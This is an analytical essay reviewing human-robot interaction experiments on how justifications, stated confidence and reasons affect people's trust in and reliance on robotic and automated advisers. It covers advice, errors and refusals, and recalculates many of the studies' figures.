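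Following more advice also exposes a player to more of its failures. A player who ignores the drones and digs an empty hole can't blame them for it. A third possibility is that players wanted to understand the system, and a comparison of outcomes didn't explain how it worked. They did rate the environment-based justifications as more interpretable. Players answered the questionnaire only once, at the end, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

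Whatever the cause, a designer who chose the justification with the highest trust rating would have left players with about one and a half fewer treasures.

Luebbers and colleagues interpret the longer time per move as a sign that environment-based justifications encourage active, analytical thinking. This is plausible, but the display could also explain the delay. The map alternated between old and new odds every 1.5 seconds, so a player who wanted to see both had to wait for it to change. Players took about a second longer on mismatch turns, which is less than one such wait. They may have spent some of that time on analysis, but the timing data cannot show how much.

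### Matching the reason to competence

Based on these results, Luebbers and colleagues recommend that designers use policy-based justifications when the robot is highly competent compared with the person, or when the person has to decide quickly. They add that greater compliance makes the person more predictable, which helps a system planning for a whole team. When the robot is less competent or the person is an expert, they recommend environment-based justifications, which leave more room for independent judgement.

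The experiment supports the first half of this rule, at least for online players with no special skill at finding treasure. It did not test the second half, because the drones were equally competent in every group. The researchers partly acknowledge this problem, warning that players who received policy-based justifications from a poor robot would probably have done significantly worse. That would be a good reason to avoid policy-based justifications, but it does not show that environment-based ones would help.

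Lower compliance with a poor adviser is useful only if people reject the wrong recommendations. For example, if an adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 percent of the time, rejecting its answer gives the right one only in the other 40 percent of cases.

| How the person responds to advice | Share of advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows 80% of it, right or wrong | 80% | 56% |
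| Follows 60% of it, right or wrong | 60% | 52% |
| Follows 75% of right advice and 35% of wrong advice | 59% | 71% |

The second and third people look almost the same if a researcher measures only compliance. But the second has become more stubborn and makes worse decisions than the first, while the third can tell good advice from bad. Environment-based justifications lowered compliance relative to policy-based ones, but because the advice in the game was usually good, researchers could not tell whether these justifications made people more stubborn or better at judging advice.

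Luebbers and colleagues also describe an augmented reality prototype that chooses between the two types of justification based on the drone's confidence. It gives a policy-based justification when confidence is high and an environment-based one when it is low. This makes sense if confidence tracks competence, but it fails when the system's estimate of its sensors' accuracy is wrong, which is the case that should worry a designer most. If the drone overestimates its detector's accuracy, its confidence that a silent site is empty will be too high, and it will give the more persuasive justification for advice that the searcher ought to doubt.

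### A robot with a faulty camera

An earlier experiment did vary the robot's ability. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had 160 people search a simulated town with a robot scout and analysed data from 140 of them. In each of three missions, the robot scanned eight buildings and called each one safe or dangerous. The participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting the gear on took time, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died, and the team had to search the whole town again.

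One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it occasionally called a dangerous building safe.

The robot's explanations came from its decision model, a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a standard way to choose actions when the true state of the world is hidden. The model contains the robot's beliefs, its sensor readings, the likely outcomes of each action and the value of those outcomes. The software used these to fill in sentence templates, so nobody had to write an explanation for each situation. Some participants heard how confident the robot was, for example "I am 78% confident about this assessment". Others heard what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had each picked up, and the rest heard only the robot's assessment.

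With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation made a large difference:

| Measure, for the faulty robot | Verdict only | With confidence | With observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

The improvements over the bare verdict were all significant except the one in compliance. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other.

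The robot was wrong in about one assessment in six, so someone who always obeyed it would have been right about 83 percent of the time. Participants who heard only the verdict did worse than that, and those who heard explanations did better. If the error rate was the same in every group, the figures imply that people who heard only the verdict followed about 78 percent of its correct assessments and 57 percent of its wrong ones. With observations, people followed about 91 percent of correct assessments and 34 percent of wrong ones, and with confidence statements, 96 and 28 percent. These estimates are rough because restarted missions repeated some buildings, but they suggest that explanations made people better at telling good advice from bad, and that most of this improvement doesn't show up in overall compliance.

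Explanations had no significant effect on anything when the robot was always right, whereas in the treasure hunt, policy-based justifications helped people working with competent drones. The difference is probably due to how much room there was to improve. Participants working with the robot learned whether it was right as soon as they entered a building, and they already followed 93 percent of its advice without any explanation. Treasure hunters who follow sound advice still dig many empty holes, so the drones' competence is harder to see and a justification can help more.

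The results give some support to showing people the evidence when the robot is weak. The experiment did not test the choice that Luebbers and colleagues recommend, because no participant received a policy-based justification. The model could have produced one, and Wang and colleagues give the example of a 33 percent probability of injury for someone who enters without protective gear.

The scout's observations also gave people more information than the drones' heatmap. If the camera detects nothing and the microphone picks up an unfriendly conversation, the participant can see that the sensors disagree and put the gear on regardless of the scout's verdict. The heatmap merges all the readings into a single probability for each square, which hides the disagreement, so people can't use it to spot a broken sensor.

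Two of the ratings are harder to interpret. Explanations raised trust in the faulty robot almost to the level of the faultless robot without explanations (6.39), although they did not improve the faulty robot's camera. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because it had become more useful, and the fact that people made better decisions supports this. But the question was about the robot's ability, which had not changed, and someone who later used the robot without explanations might trust it too much.

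People who heard confidence statements also reported that they understood how the robot made decisions, even though a percentage alone gives no information about that. Wang and colleagues found this result concerning. It is also a reason to be cautious about the treasure hunt findings, where "interpretability" meant the players' own sense that they had understood.

### Showing every option

The drones' justifications each compared two routes. Luo, Du and Yang (2020), in *Enhancing autonomy transparency*, tested a display that compares all the available options. They took the idea from design rationale, a practice in which designers record the alternatives they considered and the criteria for choosing between them.

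Their game, also a treasure hunt, takes place on a small grid with one gold bar, one monster and one or more pits. The player gains 500 points for finding the gold, loses 100 for a pit and loses 1,000 for the monster, which also ends the game. Sensors warn the player when a pit or the monster is next to them. An assistant works out which squares could be dangerous and recommends the next move.

In one condition, players saw only a red star on the recommended square. In the other, they saw a list of every square they could move to, with its expected score and the chances of meeting the monster, falling into a pit, finding the gold or finding nothing. A square that might contain a pit but not the monster has equal chances of a pit, gold and nothing, so its expected score is (−100 + 500 + 0) / 3 ≈ 133. For a safe square, the assistant gives gold and nothing equal chances, so the expected score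 is 250. The list therefore combines the odds on each square, as an environment-based justification would, with a comparison of results. Players saw it on every move, whether or not the recommendation surprised them.

Thirty-four people took part, and the analysis includes 28 of them. Each played five maps with the list and five without it, and rated their trust in the assistant after every map. Luo and colleagues report that people trusted the assistant more with the list, that higher trust led them to accept more recommendations, and that accepting more improved their scores.

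The drones' justifications did not produce this gain in trust over giving no justification. The design of the study with the list made the gain easier to detect, because each player experienced both conditions and could notice when the list was missing. The list may also be more helpful than a comparison of two routes.

The claim that trust led to acceptance is less well supported than the claim that the list raised trust, because it comes from a statistical model of how the measurements were related, and the researchers did not vary trust independently of the display. The list could have directly made people more willing to follow the assistant, by showing them that the other squares were worse, and raised their trust only as a side effect. In the drone experiment, compliance rose without an increase in trust.

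The odds were also cruder than they looked. The assistant gave every safe square a 50 percent chance of gold, regardless of how many there were, so three of them would add up to 150 percent on a map with a single gold bar. And because the researchers chose test maps where the gold was never next to the starting square, a player whose sensors detected nothing at the start would have seen a 50 percent chance of gold on two squares that could not contain it. The ranking could be sensible despite this, since it put safe squares first. People's trust still rose when they saw these numbers, which suggests that they responded more to being given a rationale than to its accuracy.

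Luo and colleagues also conclude that players calibrated their trust faster with the list. However, the assistant was highly capable throughout, so faster calibration would look the same as a faster rise in trust. Only a version with a poor assistant could separate the two, as the scout's faulty camera did.

The list shows how likely the recommended option is to go wrong, for example by giving a one-in-three chance of a pit. The drones' environment-based justifications also do this, but their policy-based ones do not. Experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that this information can matter, since showing people reasons against the assistant's answer made those with high trust in it less likely to accept its mistakes. A policy-based justification could include a similar warning that, on average, four in five digs at the western site will find nothing.

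## Giving reasons compared with stating uncertainty

Telling the searcher that four in five digs will find nothing gives her an honest estimate of the trip's chances, but not a reason to go west. The detector's silence explains why the route changed. Designers often call both kinds of information "transparency", so it is hard to tell from a study of transparency whether people needed the reasons for the advice, a statement of how sure the system was, or both.

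### Three levels of transparency

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sort what a system can show into three levels. They adapted the levels from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next.

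| Level | What the system shows | Example for the searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "Go to the western site to look for a target." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "The detector gave no signal over the eastern site." |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty | "The western site has a 20 percent chance of a target." |

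In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but an adviser can skip levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. They also do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because people should trust a system less if a display shows that it is unreliable.

The third level can cover two kinds of uncertainty, the chance that digging in the west will succeed, which is the 20 percent, and the chance that going west is the right advice. Suppose there was a one-in-four chance that the detector had iced over and stopped working before it passed over the eastern site. A dead detector is always silent and a working one is silent there 62 percent of the time, so the silence raises the chance that it is dead to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.62) ≈ 35 percent. The searcher should carry on east if the detector is dead,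 because the eastern site still has its original 30 percent chance of a target, and go west if it is working. The advice to go west therefore has a 65 percent chance of being right.

A searcher who hears only "20 percent" could easily think the adviser has little confidence in its advice. Experiments on stated uncertainty differ in which of these two numbers they gave people, which partly explains why their results differ.

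### Pilots and the chance of a safe landing

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested an automated planner that NASA was developing for emergencies in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground dispatchers. In each of six scenarios, they had to divert six aircraft under time pressure. For each aircraft, the planner recommended the runway with the best chance of a successful landing.

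In two of the scenarios, pilots saw the recommended airport and runway with basic facts such as the runway's length. In two others, they also saw the chance of landing on the first attempt, for example 55 percent. In the last two, they saw this figure and the reasons for it, with relevant factors for the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing. Pilots could always open the weather reports and approach charts the planner had used, and ask it to evaluate other airports.

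The researchers varied risk within each scenario. The best runway offered an 80 to 100 percent chance of success for three of the six aircraft, but only 40 to 65 percent for the other three, according to the planner.

Trust was lowest when pilots saw only the airport and highest when they saw the reasons. Their checking changed as follows:

| What pilots did | Aircraft | Airport only | Probability shown, with or without reasons |
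|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the weather or charts behind the advice | Low risk | 62% | 28–34% |
| | High risk | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked into other airports | Low risk | 74% | 37–38% |
| | High risk | 73% | 76–78% |

The probability seems to account for nearly all of the effect, since adding reasons made almost no difference to how often pilots checked the data or explored alternatives. The planner never gave reasons without the probability, so reasons might still be useful on their own. The study could also have missed a modest effect because it had only 12 pilots. Most of them had more than 10,000 hours of flying experience, and people with less experience might have needed the reasons more.

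Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots accepted the planner's risk estimates but, when the risk was high, did not accept that it had found the best airport. One explanation is that a lower chance of landing leaves more room for improvement. If the recommended airport offers a 90 percent chance, a perfect alternative would add 10 percentage points. If it offers 55 percent, a perfect alternative would add 45. A pilot who thinks there is one chance in ten that the planner has missed a perfect runway therefore expects to gain 1 point by looking for it in the first case and 4.5 points in the second. She can trust the planner equally in both cases and still have good reason to look harder when the chance is 55 percent.

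The probability of a successful landing was not enough for her to judge the advice, because she also needed to know how the other runways compared. A runway with a 55 percent chance of success may be a terrible choice or the best one within 200 nautical miles.

According to the abstract, pilots agreed with the planner more often as transparency increased, but the paper's statistical test showed no significant effect. Agreement was high throughout, at 73 to 95 percent, and was significantly lower for high-risk aircraft.

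The fall in checking is better supported, but it helps only if the advice is good. Pilots who skip an unnecessary check have more time for the next aircraft. But the researchers don't describe deliberately introducing errors into the planner's advice, so the study can't show whether pilots who checked less would have missed one. A displayed probability is also a poor substitute for reading the weather report, because the planner calculated it partly from the weather. If the report is out of date, the probability will be wrong too, and a pilot who sees "92 percent" has less reason to check whether the report is current.

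### When confidence information made no difference

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) did include wrong advice, and they varied reasons and confidence separately. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles based on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle. These factors were not equally important, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. An automated recommender advised the students and was right 75 percent of the time.

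For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the recommender had given each criterion. For the other half, it also showed how the recommender had calculated each score, including which conditions it had taken into account and their projected effect. Students could use this information to check the recommendations, because every wrong one came from a condition that the recommender had missed or miscalculated, and the display showed the mistake.

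About half the students also saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them, accurately, that "highly" meant 90 percent and "somewhat" meant 60 percent.

| | Less detail | More detail | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 74% | 64% |

The first two columns cover all the students and the last two cover those who saw confidence labels. The extra detail significantly improved students' ability to tell right advice from wrong. They also decided faster, reported a lighter workload and trusted the recommender more. From these averages, their decisions were correct about 82.5 percent of the time with less detail and 86.5 percent with more. They were correct 82 to 84 percent of the time in unaided practice, so advice with little detail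 may not have helped them, although they had less experience of the task then.

Nearly all of the gain came from students accepting more correct advice. They rejected about as much incorrect advice as before, even though the display now showed them where the mistake was. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that greater transparency can lead people to over-rely on incorrect advice, and cite an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

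Students who saw confidence labels did no better overall than students who didn't. But they took longer and rejected more advice, both right and wrong, when the recommender was only somewhat confident, and accepted more of both when it was highly confident. Tatasciore and colleagues think these two shifts roughly cancelled out because the two labels appeared equally often.

The labels also had little room to improve students' accuracy. When the recommender was highly confident, students chose correctly about 88 percent of the time, slightly less than the 90 percent they would have achieved by accepting all of that advice. When it was somewhat confident, they chose correctly about 82 percent of the time. If they had accepted all the highly confident advice and treated the rest as they did, their overall accuracy would have risen only from about 85 to 86 percent.

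The students could, however, have saved a good deal of effort by checking only half the missions. They gained little by saving effort, because they had no other task and up to 25 seconds for each decision. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest this may be why their result differs from those of experiments with graded alarms, in which people also had a second task without automated help. In those experiments, an alarm that distinguished a possible problem from a likely one did help.

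The checking rule leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, where a good check costs 4, the person should check the advice whether it is 60 or 90 percent likely to be right, so the label doesn't affect her decision. If she is busy and the same check costs 10, it is worthwhile only when the advice is less than 87.5 percent likely to be right. She should then check the 60 percent advice and accept the 90 percent advice, and she can use the label to tell them apart.

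Tatasciore and colleagues also compare their result with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, who gave pilots advice on ice building up in flight. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. High-confidence advice was right 89 percent of the time and low-confidence advice only 25 percent. Some pilots disagreed with all low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy on average, though it meant rejecting the quarter that was right. With only two options, rejecting advice that is right 60 percent of the time would be a mistake, because the other option is right only 40 percent of the time.

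### An ambiguous detail

A system can also give people information that bears on its uncertainty and let them interpret it. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had 60 people guide a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested leaving the planned route 18 times over three missions, and six of these suggestions were wrong. Everyone received messages from a commander that contained the information needed to spot the errors.

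One group saw only the agent's suggestion. Another also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the information. In a second experiment, the map showed possible hazards on the suggested route as well as the planned one, and the agent's reasons included every hazard and how it had weighed each one.

| What the agent gave | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6: hazards shown on the planned route only | Hazards shown on both routes |
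|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.98 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 1.50 |

In the first experiment, giving a reason cut acceptances of wrong suggestions by almost two thirds, but adding the age of the information undid most of that improvement. Both differences were statistically significant. Individual results varied widely. Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had received no reasons.

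The reason probably helped because it showed people what to check. Someone who reads "possible bomb" can look for the commander's latest message about that area, but someone who reads only "change route" has nothing specific to check.

The age of the information was harder to use. The researchers told participants what it meant but not how to take it into account. Participants would have needed to know how quickly each kind of hazard changes to turn the age into a probability. A six-hour-old report of fog is almost useless, for example, but a report of a bomb may still be accurate after six hours unless somebody has cleared the road. Wright and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity encouraged people to defer to the agent.

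People may defer for reasons other than complacency. In the first experiment, the researchers had told participants that the suggested route was at least as safe as the planned one, so someone who wasn't sure what a four-hour-old report meant could reasonably take the detour. The researchers counted this as a wrong acceptance, the same as if the person had stopped paying attention.

Trust ratings would have been misleading here, because the group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions rated the agent lowest for trust and usability. Wright and colleagues think this group had become more critical of the agent.

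Giving people more information about the routes was at least as effective as giving reasons. Among people who received no reasons, wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 in the first experiment to 0.98 in the second. Reasons made no significant difference once people could see the hazards on both routes. But people who received no reasons took longer to decide at the points where the agent was wrong, about 11 seconds compared with under 8 in the first experiment. In the doctoral thesis behind the report, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) adds that better-informed operators rejected more of the agent's advice whatever reasons it gave.

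The fall in wrong acceptances suggests that people without reasons rejected more advice because they had become better at spotting bad advice, not just because they were more stubborn. This comparison is less controlled than those within each experiment, because the two experiments used different participants and the reasons were longer in the second. Still, it supports showing the searcher the odds at both sites, as an environment-based justification does, so that she can judge the new route against the old one herself.

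### Ranges and hedges in daily use

These experiments lasted a few hours at most, and nobody's income depended on the advice. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied 51 drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps in four US cities. The drivers used a tool that recommended which hours to work and estimated what they would earn, based on other drivers' past earnings. They could use it for seven days within two weeks and were free to ignore it.

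Each driver saw one of four versions. The plain version gave average earnings for the week and for each hour, and another replaced the weekly average with daily ones. A third added ranges, from a pessimistic figure based on the 10th percentile of past earnings to an optimistic one based on the 90th. The last kept the ranges but hedged the wording, giving what a driver following the schedule would earn "on average" rather than what "you will earn".

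The researchers expected ranges to lower trust by making errors more visible. Before anyone had used the recommendations at work, the opposite happened:

| Version | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Trust during use (1 to 5) | Continued reliance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Ranges with hedging | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

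The last two columns are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for other factors, such as whether drivers thought their earnings had matched the tool's estimate. Showing ranges instead of plain averages significantly increased trust before use, but not during the trial or at the end. Adding hedging removed this initial advantage, and drivers who saw the hedging trusted the tool significantly less during the trial than those who saw ranges alone. But they still relied on it significantly more than drivers who saw plain averages.

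This is weaker evidence than it seems that an honest statement of uncertainty keeps people using a tool while lowering their opinion of it. The daily averages, which contained no information about uncertainty, increased reliance by the same amount. The measure of reliance is also problematic because it counted drivers who didn't complete the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool, along with those who said they would use it less or pause. Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished the trial, so some of the difference may reflect who got tired of the surveys.

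The perceived accuracy of the estimates mattered more consistently. On days when drivers felt they had earned at least as much as the tool had estimated, they trusted it more. They were also more likely to keep relying on it, even at the same level of trust.

In interviews, three drivers who had seen ranges said they tended to focus on the optimistic figure. One lost trust largely because he thought the pessimistic figure was too low, and neither he nor another driver could easily imagine anyone earning so little. They may have been wrong, since few people remember their worst hours accurately. But a pessimistic weekly figure can easily be too low, for example if it is calculated by multiplying a pessimistic hourly figure by the number of hours worked. Suppose a driver works 20 hours in a week, and hourly earnings are independent and roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of $25 and a standard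 deviation of $10. The 10th percentile for one hour is about $12. Multiplying by 20 gives about $244 for the week, but the true 10th percentile for the week is about $443, because all 20 hours are almost never bad in the same week.

### When a stated probability helps

A probability is most useful when it could change what the person does. A searcher who has time to check only one route in three would benefit from knowing which third the system is least sure about. If she will check every route anyway, or follow them all unchecked because it is getting dark, the probabilities will only give her more to read.

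A stated probability also has to be relevant to the decision the user faces. "A 20 percent chance of a target" helps her decide whether to dig at all, but to choose between west and east she needs the figure for both. The pilots who saw a 55 percent chance of landing and looked for a better airport might not have searched if the planner had shown that the next best runway offered 48 percent. Luo and colleagues' treasure-hunting assistant, which listed the odds for every possible move, came close to providing this kind of comparison.

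People need to be able to interpret the figure without doing their own research. A searcher can interpret "90 percent" if the system has explained what the 90 percent refers to, but needs to know how quickly that kind of information goes out of date to interpret "received four hours ago". If the system can work out the effect of the delay, it should include that effect in the probability.

Above all, the stated probability has to be accurate. Tatasciore and colleagues made sure that recommendations with a stated 90 percent probability of being right were right 90 percent of the time. A real system will overstate its confidence if its model of its sensors is wrong, and drones whose software doesn't account for ice will report complete certainty that west is better.

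A reason can help with this kind of error. If the system reports only that the eastern site has a 10 percent chance, the searcher has nothing to object to. Adding that the detector gave no signal there lets her challenge the estimate if she can see ice on the drone. Reasons are therefore worth adding when the person may know something the system does not and has time to use it. When the person has neither the knowledge nor the time, an accurate probability for each option is usually more useful.

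## Justification after an error or a refusal

When the drones reverse a route because a detector found nothing, they have made no mistake, and a justification only has to show that the new route is better. In other cases, the searcher has a grievance. The drones may have led her past a target that their detector missed. She may have called a drone over to scan a site, but it flew elsewhere. Or a drone may have reported her for digging on closed ground after she asked it not to.

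A justification has something different to change in each case (the messages are invented):

| Event | What she doubts | What a justification can change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a target | The drone's ability | Her estimate of when it fails | "Wet clay weakens the signal." |
| The drone declines a request | Its aims | Her idea of what it was doing instead | "Another searcher has fallen into a trench." |
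| The drone reports her | The norms it follows | Her view of whether it acts on defensible principles | "Your safety matters more than your privacy." |

One of these doubts can lead to the other. In the laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that a robot's failures of competence mainly affected trust in its performance. Failures of integrity did more damage to moral trust, the expectation that the robot will behave honestly and not exploit the person. In *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Nagy (2023) found the same effect on moral trust, but the two kinds of failure did not differ in their effect on performance trust. People may therefore also lose trust in the skill of a robot that lets them down on purpose, perhaps because its skill is little use to them if it won't help.

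### One mistake and one betrayal

According to *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021), people judging another person's competence give more weight to good performance than to bad, but when they judge integrity, they give more weight to bad behaviour. Nagy's explanation is that people expect even experts to make mistakes, but they expect an honest person to be honest in every situation and a dishonest person to behave well whenever it suits them.

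This can be a reasonable way to judge. Suppose the searcher is 80 percent sure that a drone is competent and 80 percent sure that it is honest. A competent drone makes an error one time in ten and an incompetent one half the time. An honest drone deceives her one time in a hundred and a dishonest one three times in ten. By Bayes' rule:

| | Belief that it is competent | Belief that it is honest |
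|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% |
| After one lapse | 44% | 12% |
| Good acts needed to get back to 80% | 3 | 10 |

It therefore matters a lot whether she sees an event as a mistake or a betrayal. A drone that flies off without explanation may have a fault, a more urgent task, or goals that don't include helping her. If it left for an urgent task, a justification can prevent most of the damage to her trust by ruling out the other two explanations.

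### Explaining an error

The best-known evidence on errors comes from *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003). In three studies, university students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They considered the aid trustworthy at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. Students who were given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more.

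An explanation like this can help by limiting the loss of trust to the conditions that caused the error. A searcher who learns that the detector misses targets under wet clay can go on trusting it over dry sand. In the Beta model, she can keep a separate count for each kind of ground, so a failure over clay lowers her trust only there. This makes her trust more specific, which helps if clay is in fact the problem. But the explanation doesn't make the detector more accurate, so if the detector is poor on all kinds of ground, her renewed trust is a mistake.

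The explanation also has to be detailed enough to be informative. In an online study described in *REX* (2024), a robot ran into a problem, repaired it by itself and explained what had happened. Participants rated their trust and satisfaction higher when the explanation included the reasoning behind the conflict and the repair than when it named only the general type of conflict. One participant concluded that "the fault was not on the robot".

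Correia, Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Fault Justification in Human-Robot Trust*, tested a much shorter message. Participants at a Portuguese university took turns with a small humanoid robot to assemble puzzles on a touchscreen. Halfway through the third and last puzzle, the robot stuttered mid-sentence and froze for 50 seconds. The game then carried on where it had stopped for some participants, while others had to start again from the first puzzle. In half of the groups with a fault, the robot said "There was a failure in my speech module" and announced that the game would continue or restart, while in the other half it said nothing about the fault. A control group played with a robot that never failed.

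The analysis covers 97 people, who rated their trust in the robot at the end:

| | Robot gave a reason | Robot said nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Game continued | 88.9 | 82.6 |
| Game restarted | 81.4 | 84.8 |
| No fault (control group) | – | 90.9 |

The justification helped only when the consequence was mild. When the game continued, people trusted the robot that gave a reason significantly more than the one that gave none, and not significantly less than a robot with no fault. When the game restarted, giving a reason made no significant difference, and average trust was slightly lower with a reason than without one.

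Correia and colleagues suspect that a bare justification was too weak to make up for the lost progress. The reason may also not have fit the event. A broken speech module explains why a robot stutters, but not why a half-finished puzzle disappears, so people who had to restart may have felt that they still had no explanation. They also played the earlier puzzles again after the fault, which gave them more trouble-free experience with the robot before they rated it. They rated the impact of this "severe" fault at only 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures that put anyone in danger.

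This study can't fully support the claim Luebbers and colleagues base on it, that trust and reliance deteriorate without justification. The robot's fault had nothing to do with its advice, and the experiment used only a questionnaire, so it did not measure reliance. Correia and colleagues also had to drop the items "dependable" and "predictable" from their trust scale because the answers to them did not fit with the rest, though those two qualities probably matter most to a person deciding whether to follow an adviser.

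The experiment shows that naming the cause of a harmless fault can improve how people rate a robot. The claim about reversed advice may still be true, but in the treasure hunt, which tested it more directly, trust did not fall significantly among players who never received a reason.

### Explaining a refusal

A refusal need not involve a fault. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, each player called the robot to one of these shared fires, and it did not come because it was helping someone else leave the building, which the player could not see. The robot told half the players only "I'm busy." It told the other half that it couldn't come right now because it needed to "go help someone evacuate the building first." In both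 groups it came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was identical.

The game asked players several times how much they trusted the robot at that moment, from 1 to 10:

| | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The reason did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, which was 3.9 points without it and 3.2 with it. But players who had read the reason regained almost all the trust they had lost, while the others regained only about half. The difference in trust between the two groups at the end was statistically significant.

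Webb and colleagues suggest that players first reacted emotionally to the rejection and only later thought about it. Players also couldn't verify the reason when they read it. The robot returned half a minute later, as the word "first" had implied, which may have made the reason more believable, while "I'm busy" gave players nothing to check.

The Beta model would not easily explain this result if every player weighted successes and failures in the same way. Both groups had similar trust after the refusal and then went through the same events, so the model would predict that their trust recovered at about the same rate. The reason given for the refusal seems to have changed how much weight players gave to the refusal or to the successes after it.

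However, the two messages differed in more than the reason. "I'm busy" is curt and does not suggest that help will come later. A fairer comparison would have been a message such as "I can't come right now, but I'll be there soon", which is polite and promises a return without giving a reason. If players had recovered just as well after reading that, the reason itself would have added nothing.

The reason also had a much smaller apparent effect on a longer trust questionnaire, which players answered before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.4 points in the group without a reason and by 5.8 in the group with one. Webb and colleagues point out that only the first decline was statistically significant, but a difference of 0.6 points between the groups is no evidence that the reason protected trust.

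A full recovery of trust might not be desirable. The robot had a good reason to stay away, so players had no cause to doubt its aims. But they had learned that it would not always come when called, and a sensible player would take that into account before entering a room with a large fire. A single question about trust can't distinguish confidence in the robot's aims from an expectation of immediate help.

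The content of the reason also matters. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had people follow a partner through a simulated military mission. The partner, a virtual human for some participants and a robot for others, warned them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, it explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk.

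Admitting the error repaired people's perceptions of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, whereas explaining the choice repaired only perceived ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners. Kox and colleagues conclude that trust is harder to repair after a choice than after an error.

This makes sense because a partner that missed a threat may still give weight to its human teammate's safety, while one that saw the risk and accepted it on her behalf has shown that it puts speed ahead of her safety. She may be right to trust the second partner less, and better wording would not solve that problem unless it hid the reason.

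The firefighting robot also made a choice, but it was to help someone in danger. Players who read the reason gave it higher ratings than before on extra questions about its integrity and whether it acted as part of the team, while those who did not read it gave lower ratings. The two games differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that justifying a refusal restores trust in a system's aims mainly when the person shares the priority it reveals. For example, a searcher would probably forgive a drone more readily for leaving her to help an injured colleague than for leaving her to improve its own map.

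### When the person thinks the action was wrong

A person may think better of a system for having priorities, even if they disagree with them. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes a robot that constructs justifications from its own rules. In a sample conversation, a person asks the robot why it did not leave a shop with everything it was supposed to get. The robot answers that doing so would have broken more important rules. When the person asks for details, it cites the rule against leaving with things it has not bought.

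In the test of this system, people trusted the robot's "ability to obey norms in a principled way" more when they read the full version of its explanations than when they read a "surface" version. They also found the full version more intelligible than either of two alternatives, so part of the gain in trust may have come from clearer language. The trust question is also narrow, because a person could agree that a robot obeys its norms in a principled way and still think that it has the wrong norms.

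Malle and Phillips studied that kind of disagreement in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*. They compared justifications, by which they mean appeals to norms and values, with mere explanations of why the robot acted.

The drone that reported the searcher might explain its action by saying, "I reported you because you had entered the closed area." It might justify the action by saying, "I reported you because the ground there could collapse, and your life matters more than keeping your secret." Only the justification shows her how the drone weighed her request against her safety.

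In all three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when the robot's action contradicted the participant's own moral view. Samples of this size can detect small differences, so the consistent result does not mean that the gain was large.

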